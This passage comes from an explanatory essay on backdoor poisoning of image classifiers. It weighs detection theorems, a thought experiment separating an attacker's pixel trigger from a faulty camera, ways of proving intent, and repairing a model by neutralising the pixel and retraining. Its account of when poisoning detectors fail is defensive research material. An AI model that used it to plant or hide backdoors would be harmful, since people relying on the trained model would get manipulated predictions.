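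This result is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, because the defender has extra information. But it does not solve the thought experiment. The test compares a suspect dataset with a clean one, so it would flag the camera dataset for the same reason it would flag the attacker's.

Pichler and colleagues' theorem shows that a detector can fail even when given the exact clean distribution. This seems harder to reconcile with Esfandiari and colleagues' guarantee, but the theorem includes attacks that have no effect on the trained model. Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective only if it makes the two prediction sets disagree, and their test checks for that same disagreement, so most of their guarantee follows from the definition.

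### Finding a mark, proving intent and repairing the model

A defender who has found the pixel needs evidence from outside the dataset to tell what caused it. The defender could ask the supplier for the original files, or for a new photograph from the same camera. If the new photograph has the same fault, an accident is much more likely. If the original files have a normal blue value at that position, the images were changed later, though faulty processing software could have done this as well as an attacker.

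The defender could repair the model without knowing whether an attacker added the mark. They could replace the blue value at that position with the average of its neighbours, in every image of every class, and retrain. This would work equally well for the attacker's dataset and the camera dataset.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks that teach a model a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many examples as the attacker used, each labelled as a trigger or not, can learn the rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure. Kaneko notes that learning exactly what activates a backdoor is different from detecting or removing it.

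When all 5,000 bird images carry the trigger, a rule learned by comparing them with the other classes could depend on feathers instead of the mark. To separate the two, the defender would need marked trucks or unmarked birds, which a wholly marked class does not supply.

Anyone making a repair must also judge which features belong to the class. Erasing a faulty pixel loses almost no useful information, but erasing the antlers from every deer would remove a feature that helps the network recognise real deer, even though it would also stop people from using antlers as a trigger.
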